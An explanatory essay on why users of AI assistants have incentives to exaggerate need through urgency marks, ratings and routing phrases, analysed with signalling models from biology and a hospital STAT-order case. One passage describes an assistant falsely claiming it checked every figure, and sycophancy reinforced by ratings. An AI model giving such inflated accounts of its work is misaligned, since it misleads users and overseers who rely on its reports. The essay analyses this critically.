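# Incentives to exaggerate need when AI assistants learn from user signals

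## Why a helpful assistant can teach its users to exaggerate

Some users of an AI assistant need more help than others. The assistant cannot observe a user's need, meaning how much that user would gain from more help, so it relies on user signals, which are whatever users say or do that the assistant acts on or that its developers train it on. If stronger signals bring more help, every user has a reason to send stronger signals. Biologists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s in young animals that beg their parents for food.

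Suppose a company gives all its staff an AI assistant. Computing capacity is limited, so the developers let people mark requests as urgent, and urgent requests jump the queue and get more of the assistant's effort. At first the mark is informative, because the people who use it have a meeting in an hour. Then someone with a report due on Thursday notices that urgent requests come back in one minute and ordinary ones in ten, and starts marking theirs urgent. Unmarked requests now take even longer, so colleagues do the same. After a few weeks nearly every request is marked urgent, and the person with the meeting waits as long as anyone else. Exaggeration here means sending a signal that normally goes with greater need than the sender has, because it brings more help. People can start doing this without being very dishonest, simply because they see that it works.

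Engineers have already built something close to this assistant. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (Hua, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler in which a small language model reads each request and assigns it an emergency level. The main model then takes requests in order of level, and within a level the one with the least remaining work goes first. In the paper's medical example, levels run from 1 (immediately life-threatening) to 5 (can wait), and a level 1 request interrupts a less urgent one already running. The response strength, or how much more help the assistant gives for each step up in the signal, is very high in such a design. A caller with a level 3 complaint gets ahead of every other level 3 request by describing the complaint in words that the small model places at level 2.

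Doctors at some hospitals have overused a priority label of this kind. They are supposed to order a scan "STAT" when they need it immediately. *RSNA 2017*, a trade-press account of a conference talk (Radiology Business, 2017), describes a study by the radiology resident Anna Trofimova and colleagues of brain MRI orders at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta from 2012 to 2015. STAT orders grew by 82 percent and routine orders by 2 percent, until 60 percent of all MRI orders were STAT. The average STAT brain scan then took 23.43 hours from start to finish, compared with 15.46 for a routine one. Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, but the label was plainly no longer getting patients scanned immediately. Of 97 doctors and other providers who answered a survey, only 4 percent knew that hospital policy was to begin a STAT scan within 30 minutes. *Defining imaging priority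 categories decreases number of STAT orders* describes another hospital, where doctors had been ordering 45 percent of all imaging as STAT, often without an emergency.

### What an assistant acts on, and when

The urgent mark is the simplest user signal. An assistant may act on several others, and each has its own cheap form of inflation.

| User signal | Example | What it suggests | How to inflate it |
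|---|---|---|---|
| Request | an "urgent" mark | how soon the person needs the answer | tick the box every time |
| Stated stakes | "my job depends on this" | how much a good answer is worth | enlarge the consequence |
| Follow-up | asking again, switching to a stronger model | the first answer fell short | complain about an adequate answer |
| Rating | thumbs up or thumbs down | how good the answer was | give extreme scores to mild opinions |
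| Click | choosing one of two drafts | which draft the person prefers | pick whatever will steer later answers |

An assistant can respond to a user's signal within the conversation, or its developers can record the signal and train on it later. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used signals in both ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based partly on explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in the prompt. OpenAI also trained the router continuously on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. A user could therefore get more computation for a trivial question immediately by typing the phrase, and users who kept switching to the stronger model helped shape how other people's questions were routed.

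Telling a model that a task is important can improve its work, even where no engineer has written a rule about stakes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven language models four kinds of writing task and had a panel of other models compare the results blind. When the prompt ended by stressing that the competition was important and that the model had to do well, the panel preferred the result in 76.8 percent of the comparisons it decided. The improvement was clear in 25 of 28 pairings of model and task, and was larger for essays (84.0 percent) than for translation (61.8 percent). But when the prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model won, it made no clear difference whether the model had earlier ranked that outcome high or low. The panel preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is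 about chance.

Two things limit that result. The exhortation combined a claim about importance with a plain demand for good work, so it is unclear which of them affected the models, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models of the time. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effects of motivating language varied by model and wording, and showed up more in effort than in the quality of the outcome. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on the model in question. Where the effect exists, and the better essay takes nothing away from anyone else, the obvious remedy is to write the better essay for everyone.

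Training on preferences works more slowly. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The difference between two scores determines the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. In the common formula that chance is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88 percent. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The reward model scores a vast number of answers that no person will ever read, and it reproduces any slant in the original judgements. If people who write "urgent" choose the answer that shows more visible effort, training will make the assistant show more effort when a request contains that word, although nobody decided that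 it should.

### One user and a shared goal

None of this makes exaggeration inevitable. The standard model of a machine that helps a person is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a game in which the machine acts on behalf of one human, starts out uncertain about that human's payoffs, and has to infer them from what the human does. Both sides want the same result, so the person has an incentive to teach the machine as well as possible.

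A false report gains the user nothing here, as a small example shows. Suppose a user with need n gets a benefit of n from each unit of effort, and an effort of a units imposes a burden of a²/2 in waiting and computing, all of it on the user. The net benefit is na − a²/2, which is largest when a = n. A user with need 4 who reports 4 gets 4 units of effort and a net benefit of 16 − 8 = 8. If the same user reports 6 and the assistant believes it, the net benefit is 24 − 18 = 6. The result doesn't depend on these numbers, because an assistant that knows the true need and maximises this user's net benefit already does what is best for the user, and a false report can only move it away from that choice.

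In the office, that would be an assistant who serves only one employee, and that employee pays the whole bill. An employee who marked everything urgent would be paying for speed the work does not need.

### Where interests come apart

Real assistants serve many people from one pool of computing. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines a request's priority as the share of the other waiting requests that it goes ahead of, so the first in line has priority 1 and the last has 0. In a batch of n requests, these priorities always add up to n/2, so raising one person's priority lowers other people's by the same total amount. The paper reports that most large providers ration priority through two or three service tiers at fixed prices. A box that lets users mark requests as urgent for free does not ration priority.

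If other users bear half the cost of the effort in the example, the user's own payoff becomes 4a − a²/4. An honest report of 4 then yields 16 − 4 = 12, while reporting 8 yields 32 − 16 = 16, the user's maximum. Exaggerating in this way raises the other users' share of the cost from 4 to 16 and reduces the total payoff across all users from 8 to 0.

Exaggeration can also harm people who are not users. If a user marks a report urgent and the assistant messages three colleagues for missing figures at nine in the evening, it disrupts their evening to get the user the report. The provider's interests can also differ from the user's. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a provider that wants to limit the cost of serving a user and the risk that the user cancels, while the user wants a good answer soon. These interests conflict most when users are unlikely to cancel, because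 the provider then loses little by sending them to a worse model. A subscriber who suspects this has a motive to make every task sound hard.

What a user wants now can conflict with their own later interests. Suppose a trainee who has to learn to write contracts asks the office assistant for a finished draft. An assistant that gave weight to the trainee's later interests would explain the clauses and let the trainee try. The trainee could probably get the draft instead by saying "Urgent, the client is waiting", but would be worse off for it in six months' time.

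Pooled feedback gives users another reason to exaggerate. When developers train one model on everybody's ratings, each rating slightly influences how the assistant treats all users. Someone who mildly prefers long answers, and would honestly rate a long one 4 out of 5 and a short one 3, can rate them 5 and 1 instead. In a simple average, this makes their preference count four times as much. Fickinger and colleagues identify the same incentive in assistance games with many people, where each person may gain by misrepresenting their preferences to a machine that serves the group.

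Users can have reason to exaggerate even without a conflict of interest. Suppose the developers notice that people overstate urgency and set the assistant to halve every claim. If the earlier user with need 4, who bears the full cost, says "4", the assistant now provides 2 units of effort and the payoff is 8 − 2 = 6. Saying "8" brings the right amount of effort and a payoff of 8. The user has to overstate to be understood, and a newcomer who speaks plainly does worst. If the developers respond with a bigger discount, the claims will grow again. Something similar may have happened at Grady, where honest "routine" orders were apparently too slow for many doctors. In the survey that Radiology Business reported, only 16 percent said they would still order STAT if they could count on a routine MRI within 24 hours. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but the result suggests that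 much of the inflation came from distrust of the routine channel.

### Begging, and how far it resembles this

Young birds that call for food pose the same problem to their parents. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained why the two sides should disagree. A parent is equally related to each of its young, so natural selection favours feeding a chick as long as the chick gains more than its siblings lose, including those not yet hatched. The chick is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favours a chick that goes on demanding food until its siblings lose twice what it gains. Trivers called the disagreement between those two points parent-offspring conflict. The same arithmetic applies to the office user who bears half the cost of the assistant's effort. Chick and user each count only half of the total loss and so ask for too much, but for different reasons.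 The chick gives its siblings' losses half weight because they are kin, while the user ignores the part of the bill that other people pay.

If every chick overstated its hunger, parents would do better to ignore the calls, yet in many species they respond. One explanation goes back to *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975), which is about courtship and does not discuss begging. Zahavi asked why females should prefer males whose ornaments put the males in danger. A peacock's train makes him easier for predators to see and slower to escape, so a male who carries a large one and is still alive has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed. Zahavi called the handicap "a simple way to exclude bluff". He offered his examples as illustrations and said they were not proof.

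Later biologists adapted the idea to begging. Courtship displays advertise quality, and strong males can sustain them more easily. Begging instead advertises need, and a hungry chick has more to gain from the same demanding call. Davis, Karpanty and colleagues (2019), in *Begging behavior as an honest signal of need and parent–offspring association*, list the drawbacks that may limit begging: it uses energy, attracts predators and possibly parasites, and harms the chick's own relatives. They also note that begging can stay honest without large drawbacks where a chick has little to gain by cheating. Neither condition holds in an office where marking a request urgent has no drawback for the sender and a long queue gives people much to gain by exaggerating.

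The parallel is weak in some places. A chick that takes too much from its siblings damages copies of its own genes, which sets some limit to its demands, but users are not kin and lose nothing by pushing a stranger down the queue. Users also have language. They can say that the board meets at three, and the assistant can ask to see the agenda, which no parent bird can do, but they can also lie about the meeting. And people change tactics within a day, while natural selection takes generations. At Grady, senior residents told their juniors to order STAT if they wanted a scan done quickly. Biologists mostly use their models to find an equilibrium, where neither sender nor receiver gains by changing strategy alone. In an office where users swap tips at lunch and developers update the model every few months, the two sides may never reach one.

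The assistant can also be the sender. When people rate its answers, the user is the receiver, and the assistant can overstate how good its work is. It might reply to the urgent request, "I have treated this as a top priority and checked every figure," after doing no more than usual. If people rate that reply higher, training on the ratings will make such claims more common, whether or not the assistant does the checking. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, can have the same cause. Anyone who runs such an assistant has to check its claims against what it did, as well as users' claims against what they need.

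## Working out whether exaggeration pays and what keeps a signal honest

In 1991 the British biologist John Maynard Smith published a small model of asking for help, and most later theorists have built on it or disputed it. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan statesman who, as the story goes, lay wounded at the battle of Zutphen and gave his water to a comrade, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine." The model gives a rule for when exaggerating need benefits the one asking. The rule uses only a handful of quantities, and a designer can make a fair guess at most of them.

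### The Sir Philip Sidney game

One player, the receiver, holds a bottle of water that the two players cannot share. The other, the sender, is either needy or healthy, and only the sender knows which. The sender asks for the water or stays silent, and the receiver then hands it over or keeps it.

Payoffs are chances of survival. Whoever drinks the water has a chance of 1, and a receiver who gives it away has a chance of 1 − d. Without the water, a needy sender's chance is 1 − a and a healthy sender's is 1 − b, where a is larger than b. Asking lowers the sender's chance of survival by c, whatever the receiver then does. Because the players are relatives, each adds r times the other's payoff to its own, where r is one half for a parent and its offspring. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) point out in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* that the model also fits unrelated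 individuals with a stake in each other's survival, such as a mated pair.

Suppose the receiver gives the water to anyone who asks and to nobody else. A needy sender who asks gets 1 − c, plus r(1 − d) on the receiver's account. A needy sender who stays silent gets 1 − a, plus r. Asking is therefore better if

1 − c + r(1 − d) > 1 − a + r, which simplifies to c < a − rd.

A healthy sender faces the same choice with b in place of a, and does better to stay silent if c > b − rd. So needy senders ask and healthy ones don't when the signalling cost lies between two limits:

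b − rd < c < a − rd.

The term rd appears on both sides because a sender who cares about the receiver loses something when the receiver goes thirsty. For the receiver to want to act on the signal, giving to a needy sender must be worthwhile (ra > d), and so must refusing a healthy one (rb < d). When all these conditions hold, the game has a separating equilibrium, in which senders with different levels of need send different signals and the receiver learns the need exactly.

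With a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the receiver wants to help needy senders, because ra = 0.4 is more than d, and to refuse healthy ones, because rb = 0.15 is less. Since rd = 0.1, the signal stays honest only if c, the amount a sender loses by asking, is between 0.2 and 0.7. A healthy sender gains 0.15 by lying if c is only 0.05, and even needy senders stay silent if c is 0.75.

A user of the office assistant may not care about the strangers further down the queue. The sender's rd is then zero, and the range of costs that keeps the signal honest moves up to between 0.3 and 0.8. A cost of 0.25 would keep a relative honest, but this user gains 0.05 from every lie. The user's indifference doesn't change the receiver's r, which can stay at 0.5 because the developers decide how much weight the assistant gives to a user's needs.

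A request can be honest even if making it does the sender no harm, as long as the healthy sender and the receiver agree about who should drink. If b were 0.05, a healthy sender would gain 0.05 from the water and lose 0.1 through the receiver's thirst, so it would have no reason to ask. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith called this result "sort of obvious" but said he had not thought of it until he built the model. Similarly, in the office, a user who has to wait for a slow reasoning model will not request it to fix a typo.

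### When an honest signal costs more than it is worth

Signalling lowers the sender's payoff by c and, because the receiver cares about the sender, lowers the receiver's by rc. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared the separating equilibrium with the outcome when nobody signals. Without signals, the receiver has to go by the average sender. If a share m of senders are needy, the receiver does better by giving to everyone than by giving to nobody when d < r(ma + (1 − m)b). With the numbers above, this holds when more than a fifth of senders are needy.

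The table below shows the average payoffs at c = 0.2, the lowest cost that still supports honesty. At this cost, a healthy sender gets the same payoff from lying as from staying silent, and the calculation assumes it stays silent.

| Share of senders who are needy | What the players do | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | signal honestly | 1.20 | 1.275 |
| Half | give to all, no signals | 1.40 | 1.30 |
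| Half | give to nobody, no signals | 0.95 | 1.225 |
| A tenth | signal honestly | 1.20 | 1.335 |
| A tenth | give to all, no signals | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| A tenth | give to nobody, no signals | 1.15 | 1.325 |

When half of the senders are needy, honest signals make both sides worse off than giving the water to everyone. The signals let the receiver avoid wasting water on healthy senders, and it gains 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 from each one it refuses. But each needy sender loses 0.2 by asking, which lowers the receiver's payoff by half as much, 0.1. Because half of the senders are healthy and half are needy, the receiver gains 0.025 and loses 0.05 on average.

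If a tenth of senders are needy, a receiver without signals would give to nobody. Signals let the receiver save the needy tenth, which leaves both sides better off. The sender would like the receiver to give to all, but that isn't an equilibrium because the receiver would rather keep the water. Both sides prefer signals when fewer than a fifth of senders are needy, and both prefer giving to all when more than a third are. Between a fifth and a third, the receiver prefers signals but the sender doesn't.

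Players can get stuck in the worse arrangement because senders and receivers would have to change together to leave it. If a needy sender stops asking while the receiver still expects signals, the receiver takes silence as a sign of health and the sender gets no help. If the receiver stops listening while senders keep asking, the effort they put into asking is still lost. The developers of an assistant can coordinate the change more easily than a parent bird can, because they can announce a new rule to everybody on the same day.

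Bergstrom and Lachmann also explain how the cost can outgrow the benefit. The lower limit, b − rd, contains no m because it depends only on what a healthy sender would gain by lying, however common healthy senders are. The value of the information, though, depends heavily on how common each kind of sender is. A very rare type with a lot to gain from lying can therefore raise the cost for everyone else. In a version of the game where both players' conditions vary continuously and evenly between 0 and 1, they found that costly signalling leaves both players worse off than guessing whenever r is below about 0.816. For parents and offspring, r is 0.5, well below that threshold.

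Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had two reinforcement-learning agents play the game repeatedly and learn strategies by trial and error. Most pairs settled on giving the water without any signal. That fits the comparison above, but it is weak evidence against signals in general, because the results shown are for a sender who is always thirsty and one who never is. In both cases the sender's need never varies, so a signal adds no information.

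### When need comes in degrees

Chicks can be slightly hungry or very hungry, and parents can give a little food or a lot. The biologist H. C. J. Godfray published a model of this case in 1991, and the economists Nöldeke and Samuelson simplified it in 1999. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, restate it with Godfray's numbers. In their notation, c is the offspring's condition, not the cost of a signal, so a low c means a needier chick.

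A parent has an amount Z of food and gives the chick z of it. The chick's benefit is U(1 − e^(−cz)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off at U. The parent keeps Z − z, and each unit it keeps is worth G to it through the offspring it will raise later. Godfray set U = 1 and G = 0.08. The parent weights the chick's benefit by γ, and the chick weights the parent's remaining food by ψ, where both weights are one half.

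The parent does best to stop feeding when the next unit of food is worth as much to it in the chick as in store, which happens when γUce^(−cz) = G. Solving for z gives ln(γUc/G)/c. For a chick in condition 0.5, this is ln(3.125)/0.5, or about 2.28 units. The chick would like feeding to continue until Uce^(−cz) = ψG, which gives ln(12.5)/0.5, or about 5.05 units, more than twice what the parent wants to give.

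Nöldeke and Samuelson asked what signalling cost would close that gap. Their answer is

cost = (1/γ − ψ) × G × (z − z₀),

where z is what the parent gives this chick and z₀ is what it gives the least needy one. With Godfray's numbers the factor in front is (2 − 0.5) × 0.08 = 0.12 for each extra unit of food. A parent that counts the chick's benefit at half weight stops feeding when the next unit is worth less than 0.16 to the chick. The chick, which counts the parent's loss at half weight, would stop only at 0.04. If every extra unit also costs the chick 0.12 in begging, it stops at 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, exactly where the parent wants it to. The signalling cost works as a price per unit of help.

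The next table applies the formula to four chicks, taking condition 3 as the least needy in the population.

| Condition | Parent's best transfer | Chick's best transfer | Cost of the honest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 5.05 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 3.22 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.44 | 0 |

If the chick in condition 1 begs as though it were in condition 0.5, it gets 0.45 more units of food. This raises its own benefit by 0.058, but it loses 0.018 through its parent's loss. If begging did the chick no harm, the lie would leave it 0.040 better off. But the stronger signal sets it back an extra 0.054, so it ends up 0.014 worse off than if it had told the truth.

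Nöldeke and Samuelson concluded that how much a chick must give up to signal honestly depends on how much its parent gives up by helping. The chick's condition matters only because it affects how much the parent gives. An assistant's developer could read this as advice to charge users for the assistant's effort in proportion to the burden it puts on other people, without estimating what the effort is worth to each user.

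The model works only for chicks in condition 0.5 or better. A chick in much worse condition gains so little from food that the parent's best transfer starts to fall again, and Godfray left those chicks out. Similarly, a user whose hard disk has failed an hour before a deadline is desperate, but extra effort from a writing assistant may do little for them.

### What a lie costs and what an honest signal costs

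Godfray, and Nöldeke and Samuelson after him, assumed that a given signal costs every chick the same. The 2019 paper drops that assumption. A strong chick may find it easier to call loudly than a weak one, or the reverse, and the cost then depends on condition as well as on the signal. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar found a second cost rule that also keeps signals honest. In it the cost is proportional to what the chick gains:

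cost = (1 − γψ) × (the chick's benefit from z − its benefit from z₀).

With Godfray's numbers, this is three quarters of the gain. The chick in condition 0.5 now loses 0.220 by sending its honest signal, up from 0.156 under the old rule, and still receives 2.28 units.

Any weighted mix of the two rules also works as long as the weights add up to 1, so there are infinitely many such mixes. With equal weights, the same chick's cost is 0.188. One weight can also be larger than 1 if the other is negative. With a weight of 5 on the old rule and −4 on the new one, the cost is 5 × 0.156 − 4 × 0.220, or about −0.10, which means the needy chick gains from begging even before it is fed. Its signal is still honest, and the chick in condition 1 that pretends to be in condition 0.5 now loses 0.055, about four times as much as under the old rule.

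A later paper by an overlapping team, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gives the general solution. They write the sender's payoff as a benefit B, which depends on the help z, plus a trade-off T, which covers everything else that asking for that much help does to the sender. If ẑ is what the receiver would give with full knowledge of the sender's condition q, then honesty requires

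T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

D(q) is the cost of the signal to an honest sender. It can be positive, zero or negative, because the conditions for honesty don't restrict it. The next term cancels the benefit that a sender would get from asking for slightly more than ẑ. The squared term makes the sender's payoff peak at the honest request, so a sender loses by asking for more or less. These two terms describe the consequences of deviating from honesty, and they alone keep the signal honest. They are separate from D(q) when benefits and costs are added together. When benefits and costs are multiplied, the terms affect one another, but honest signals can still have zero or negative cost.

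The two-type game shows the same thing with less algebra. Suppose each request carries a penalty, meaning a reduction in the sender's payoff, which can differ between needy senders asking honestly and healthy senders asking falsely. With the numbers used earlier, honesty requires a penalty of at least 0.2 for false requests and no more than 0.7 for honest ones, so honest requests can carry no penalty at all. If half the senders are needy, the receiver's payoff is 1.275 when every request carries a penalty of 0.2 and 1.325 when only false requests do. Giving to everyone yields 1.30, so the signals are worth having only in the second case.

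This seriously undermines the handicap principle, Zahavi's proposal that signals are reliable because they are costly. The 2023 paper says that biologists should reject it. Honesty does become costly again under two further assumptions: that stronger signals always cost more, and that the senders with the weakest signals bear no cost. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept that the second assumption may be realistic but deny that honesty logically requires it. Both assumptions are natural for a tick box, so if a designer relies only on the effort of ticking, honest users bear that cost too. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), a laboratory experiment with human participants, supports the emphasis on trade-offs. Researchers on begging have largely adopted this emphasis as well. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component,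 dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, describe a shift in the theory from the costs that honest signallers bear to the incentives facing a signaller who might behave differently. Measuring how much energy a begging chick spends, as many biologists have done, therefore can't settle whether begging is honest.

There are fairly ordinary ways for an assistant to give lying a drawback that honesty doesn't have. Suppose it asks a user with an urgent request what the meeting is about, and uses the reply to decide what to put in the report. A user with a real meeting gets a better report for ten seconds of typing, so the signalling cost is negative. A user who invents a meeting gets a report written for an audience that doesn't exist. The designer has to check whether this makes the report worse by enough to outweigh the faster service.

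The general formula's guarantee covers only small departures from the honest request, because the higher-order terms, written as three dots, are unconstrained. A user who turns "by tomorrow" into "in an hour" may therefore be deterred while one who claims that a patient is dying is not. The formula also doesn't establish whether a population that starts out dishonest will ever become honest.

Repeated interaction can make lying hurt the sender even when sending a signal does not. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) describes a parent that never learns whether a particular call was honest but notices how often each chick calls. It feeds a calling chick only if the chick's rate of calling stays at or below a limit. If the limit equals the share of the time that the chick is needy, the chick does best to call whenever it is needy and at no other time, because each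 false call uses up one it could have made when needy.

Suppose people in the office have a genuine emergency in one request out of ten, and the assistant honours urgent marks only from people who use them on at most one request in ten. Nobody then gains by wasting a mark on Thursday's report. The limit has to be about right. If it is set at two in ten instead, the model predicts that users will mark all their emergencies plus one in nine of their ordinary requests, so half of all marks will be false. A single limit also puts people at a disadvantage if their jobs bring more emergencies than other people's.

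### Partly honest signals

A separating equilibrium is demanding because the receiver must be able to distinguish every level of need, and a less informative signal may be enough. In a pooling equilibrium, senders with several different levels of need send the same signal, so the receiver can't tell them apart. The receiver learns nothing if all senders use the same signal, but still learns something if they split into two or more pools.

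Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, give an example with three equally common kinds of sender: desperate, needy and healthy. Half of the receivers can spare the resource more easily than the rest. The game has four equilibria. In the first, all three kinds of sender use the same signal, and in the second, each kind uses a different one. In the third, desperate and needy senders share a signal with a cost of 0.1, while healthy senders use a free one. In the fourth, the costly signal has a cost of 0.2, so only desperate senders use it, and needy and healthy senders share the free one. Receivers treat all senders who share a signal as having that group's average need.

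Lachmann and Bergstrom proved that senders who share a signal can't skip a level of need, so desperate and healthy senders can't share a signal that needy senders avoid. The less a sender needs help, the less it gains from extra help, so if a healthy sender finds the more burdensome signal worthwhile, a needy one must too. Lachmann and Bergstrom also showed that sharing a signal deals with the rare type of sender that makes signalling more burdensome for everyone. The common senders can use a less burdensome signal and let the rare type cheat by copying them.

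Pools can form even when signals cost nothing. *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) shows that free, honest signals are possible in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions, and that they leave all participants better off than the alternatives earlier authors had explored.

The office user in the earlier example bears half the cost of the assistant's effort and so wants twice the effort that is best overall. If such users could report any number for free, they would all report double their need. Suppose instead that needs are spread evenly from 0 to 12 and there are only two labels, with users whose needs are below 2 choosing "ordinary" and the rest choosing "urgent". The assistant does best by giving each group the effort that suits its average member, which is 1 unit for ordinary requests and 7 for urgent ones. A user with need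 1 wants 2 units, which is closer to 1 than to 7, and so honestly chooses "ordinary". A user with need 4 wants 8 and chooses "urgent". A user with need 2 wants 4, exactly halfway between 1 and 7, and is indifferent. Nobody gains by switching labels, even though the labels are free.

Coarse labels keep users honest here because they allow only large exaggerations. A user with need 1 would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only false label available would make them sit through far more effort than the task needs. A third label would add less than a designer might hope. The cuts would fall at about 0.34 and 2.06, so the extra label would sort the least needy users more finely and leave nearly everyone else in the same large group.

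Requests for more effort stay informative only if users bear some of the burden of that effort, such as a longer wait. Priority in a queue rarely imposes such a burden, since hardly anybody is worse off for an early answer. If no label burdens the sender, every user picks the one that brings more, and the assistant learns nothing from the labels. A choice between a quick answer and a slow, thorough one is therefore much more likely to stay informative than an urgent mark that anyone can use without penalty.

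Signals can also be partly honest. In a hybrid equilibrium, needy senders always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the receiver sometimes responds. Kane and Zollman (2015) explain in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* that this requires a signalling cost above zero but below the level needed for full honesty, and a receiver that prefers to give nothing when it knows nothing about the sender.

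The earlier numbers meet those conditions when a tenth of senders are needy and the signal costs 0.1. The receiver is indifferent about responding to a signal if a fifth of signals come from needy senders, which happens when healthy senders signal four times out of nine. Healthy senders are indifferent about signalling if the receiver responds half the time, because a 50% chance of gaining 0.2 just offsets the cost of 0.1. Four out of five signals are false, but a signal still doubles the probability that the sender is needy, from one in ten to one in five.

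The receiver's payoff in this hybrid equilibrium is 1.30, less than the 1.325 it would get if nobody signalled and it gave to nobody. This is because it does equally well whether it answers or ignores a signal, but also shares in the senders' signalling costs. The sender's payoff is 1.175, between the 1.15 it gets without signals and the 1.20 it gets with full honesty. Users and an assistant can thus settle into a stable pattern in which urgent marks carry some information but the assistant would do better without them.

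Kane and Zollman used simulations to test which equilibria were likely to arise. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game, started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, and let strategies that did better than average become more common. In almost half of the versions that allow fully honest, costly signalling, very few starting points led to it. When senders could choose between a low-cost and a high-cost signal, so that both outcomes were possible in the same game, the partly honest hybrid equilibrium was more likely in the vast majority of versions. The simulations had no mutation or random drift and covered only two levels of need. Still, a designer should expect a slightly costly urgent mark to become partly honest more readily than a very costly one becomes perfectly honest.

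### A checklist for the urgent-request assistant

Each quantity in the game has a counterpart in the office. The designer should express them all in one unit, and minutes of working time are usually adequate.

| Quantity | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| a, the needy sender's loss without help | time lost when someone with a real deadline has to wait in the ordinary queue |
| b, the healthy sender's loss without help | time lost when someone without a deadline has to wait |
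| d, the cost of giving | total delay that one queue jump causes other people |
| The sender's r | how much users mind delaying the others; assume zero for strangers |
| The receiver's r | how much a minute of this user's time counts compared with a minute of other people's |
| m, the share of needy senders | share of requests that have a real deadline |
| Cost of an honest signal | time that a truthful user spends on marking and explaining the request |
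| Cost of a lie | the same for an untruthful user, plus anything lost later, such as a worse answer, a used-up mark or a penalty after an audit |

Suppose a user with a deadline loses 40 minutes by waiting, any other user loses 5, and each queue jump delays other people by 8 minutes in total. If the company counts everyone's time equally, it wants only requests with deadlines to jump the queue. Users who care only about their own time will be honest if falsely marking a request as urgent loses them more than 5 minutes and truthfully marking one loses them less than 40. Ticking a box takes about a second either way, so exaggerating saves nearly 5 minutes each time. If users gave their colleagues' time half the weight of their own, a false mark would only have to lose them more than 5 − 4 = 1 minute to deter them. Telling people whom they are about to delay might therefore achieve part of what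 a charge would.

The estimate of b needs the most care. Estimating b at 5 minutes when it is really 15 makes the minimum deterrent against lying far too weak, while estimating a at 40 minutes when it is really 60 doesn't change it. The average value of b isn't enough either, because a few people without deadlines might gain 30 minutes by jumping the queue. Stopping them might mean burdening every honest user, so it may be better to let them cheat.

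Before charging anyone, the designer should also work out what it would cost to do without signals. The company can't give everyone priority, but it could buy enough computing to make the ordinary queue fast. If many requests have real deadlines, the extra computing may cost less than the value of the time people would otherwise spend proving those deadlines.

Estimates of how much time or effort a signal takes also go out of date. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) uses signalling theory to argue that AI systems can make cooperation harder by making thinking easier. If users must write a paragraph to justify an urgent request, writing it may once have taken a liar the 6 minutes needed to deter lying. Now the liar can get the paragraph from another chatbot in a few seconds.

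## What experiments on begging animals found

Models can show when an honest signal would last, but biologists need experiments to find out how much a parent can learn from a chick's begging, how much begging harms the chick, and whether chicks learn to exaggerate. They have run most of these experiments on nestling birds, because they can control when a chick eats and film what it does when a parent arrives.

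### Does begging track need, and how finely?

Hungry chicks beg more. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido reviewed earlier studies of birds and found that hungrier chicks begged in more intense postures in 32 of 33 studies and called more in 24 of 27. The difference can be large. In *Size matters but hunger prevails*, a study of blue tits, nestlings begged for an average of 4.52 seconds after going without food, compared with 2.37 seconds in a control period.

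A clear average difference in begging can still leave a parent largely unsure about any one chick's need. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido measured this uncertainty in a study of spotless starlings published in October 2026. They filmed 24 broods of six-day-old chicks in central Spain for three hours in the early morning and scored 934 feedings. At each visit by a parent, they noted which chick begged first and how far each one stretched, on a scale from 0 (no begging) to 4 (body fully upright, sometimes with flapping wings). The film also showed how long it had been since each chick last ate.

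Before looking at a chick, a parent is uncertain how long ago the chick last ate. Information theory measures that uncertainty as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible length of time. The researchers calculated the average percentage by which H falls once the parent has seen the signal, from 0 percent for a useless signal to 100 percent for a perfect one. Posture reduced H by 2.4 to 2.6 percent, depending on how the researchers grouped the times, and begging order reduced it by 0.4 to 0.7 percent. Together they reduced it by 3.3 to 4.1 percent.

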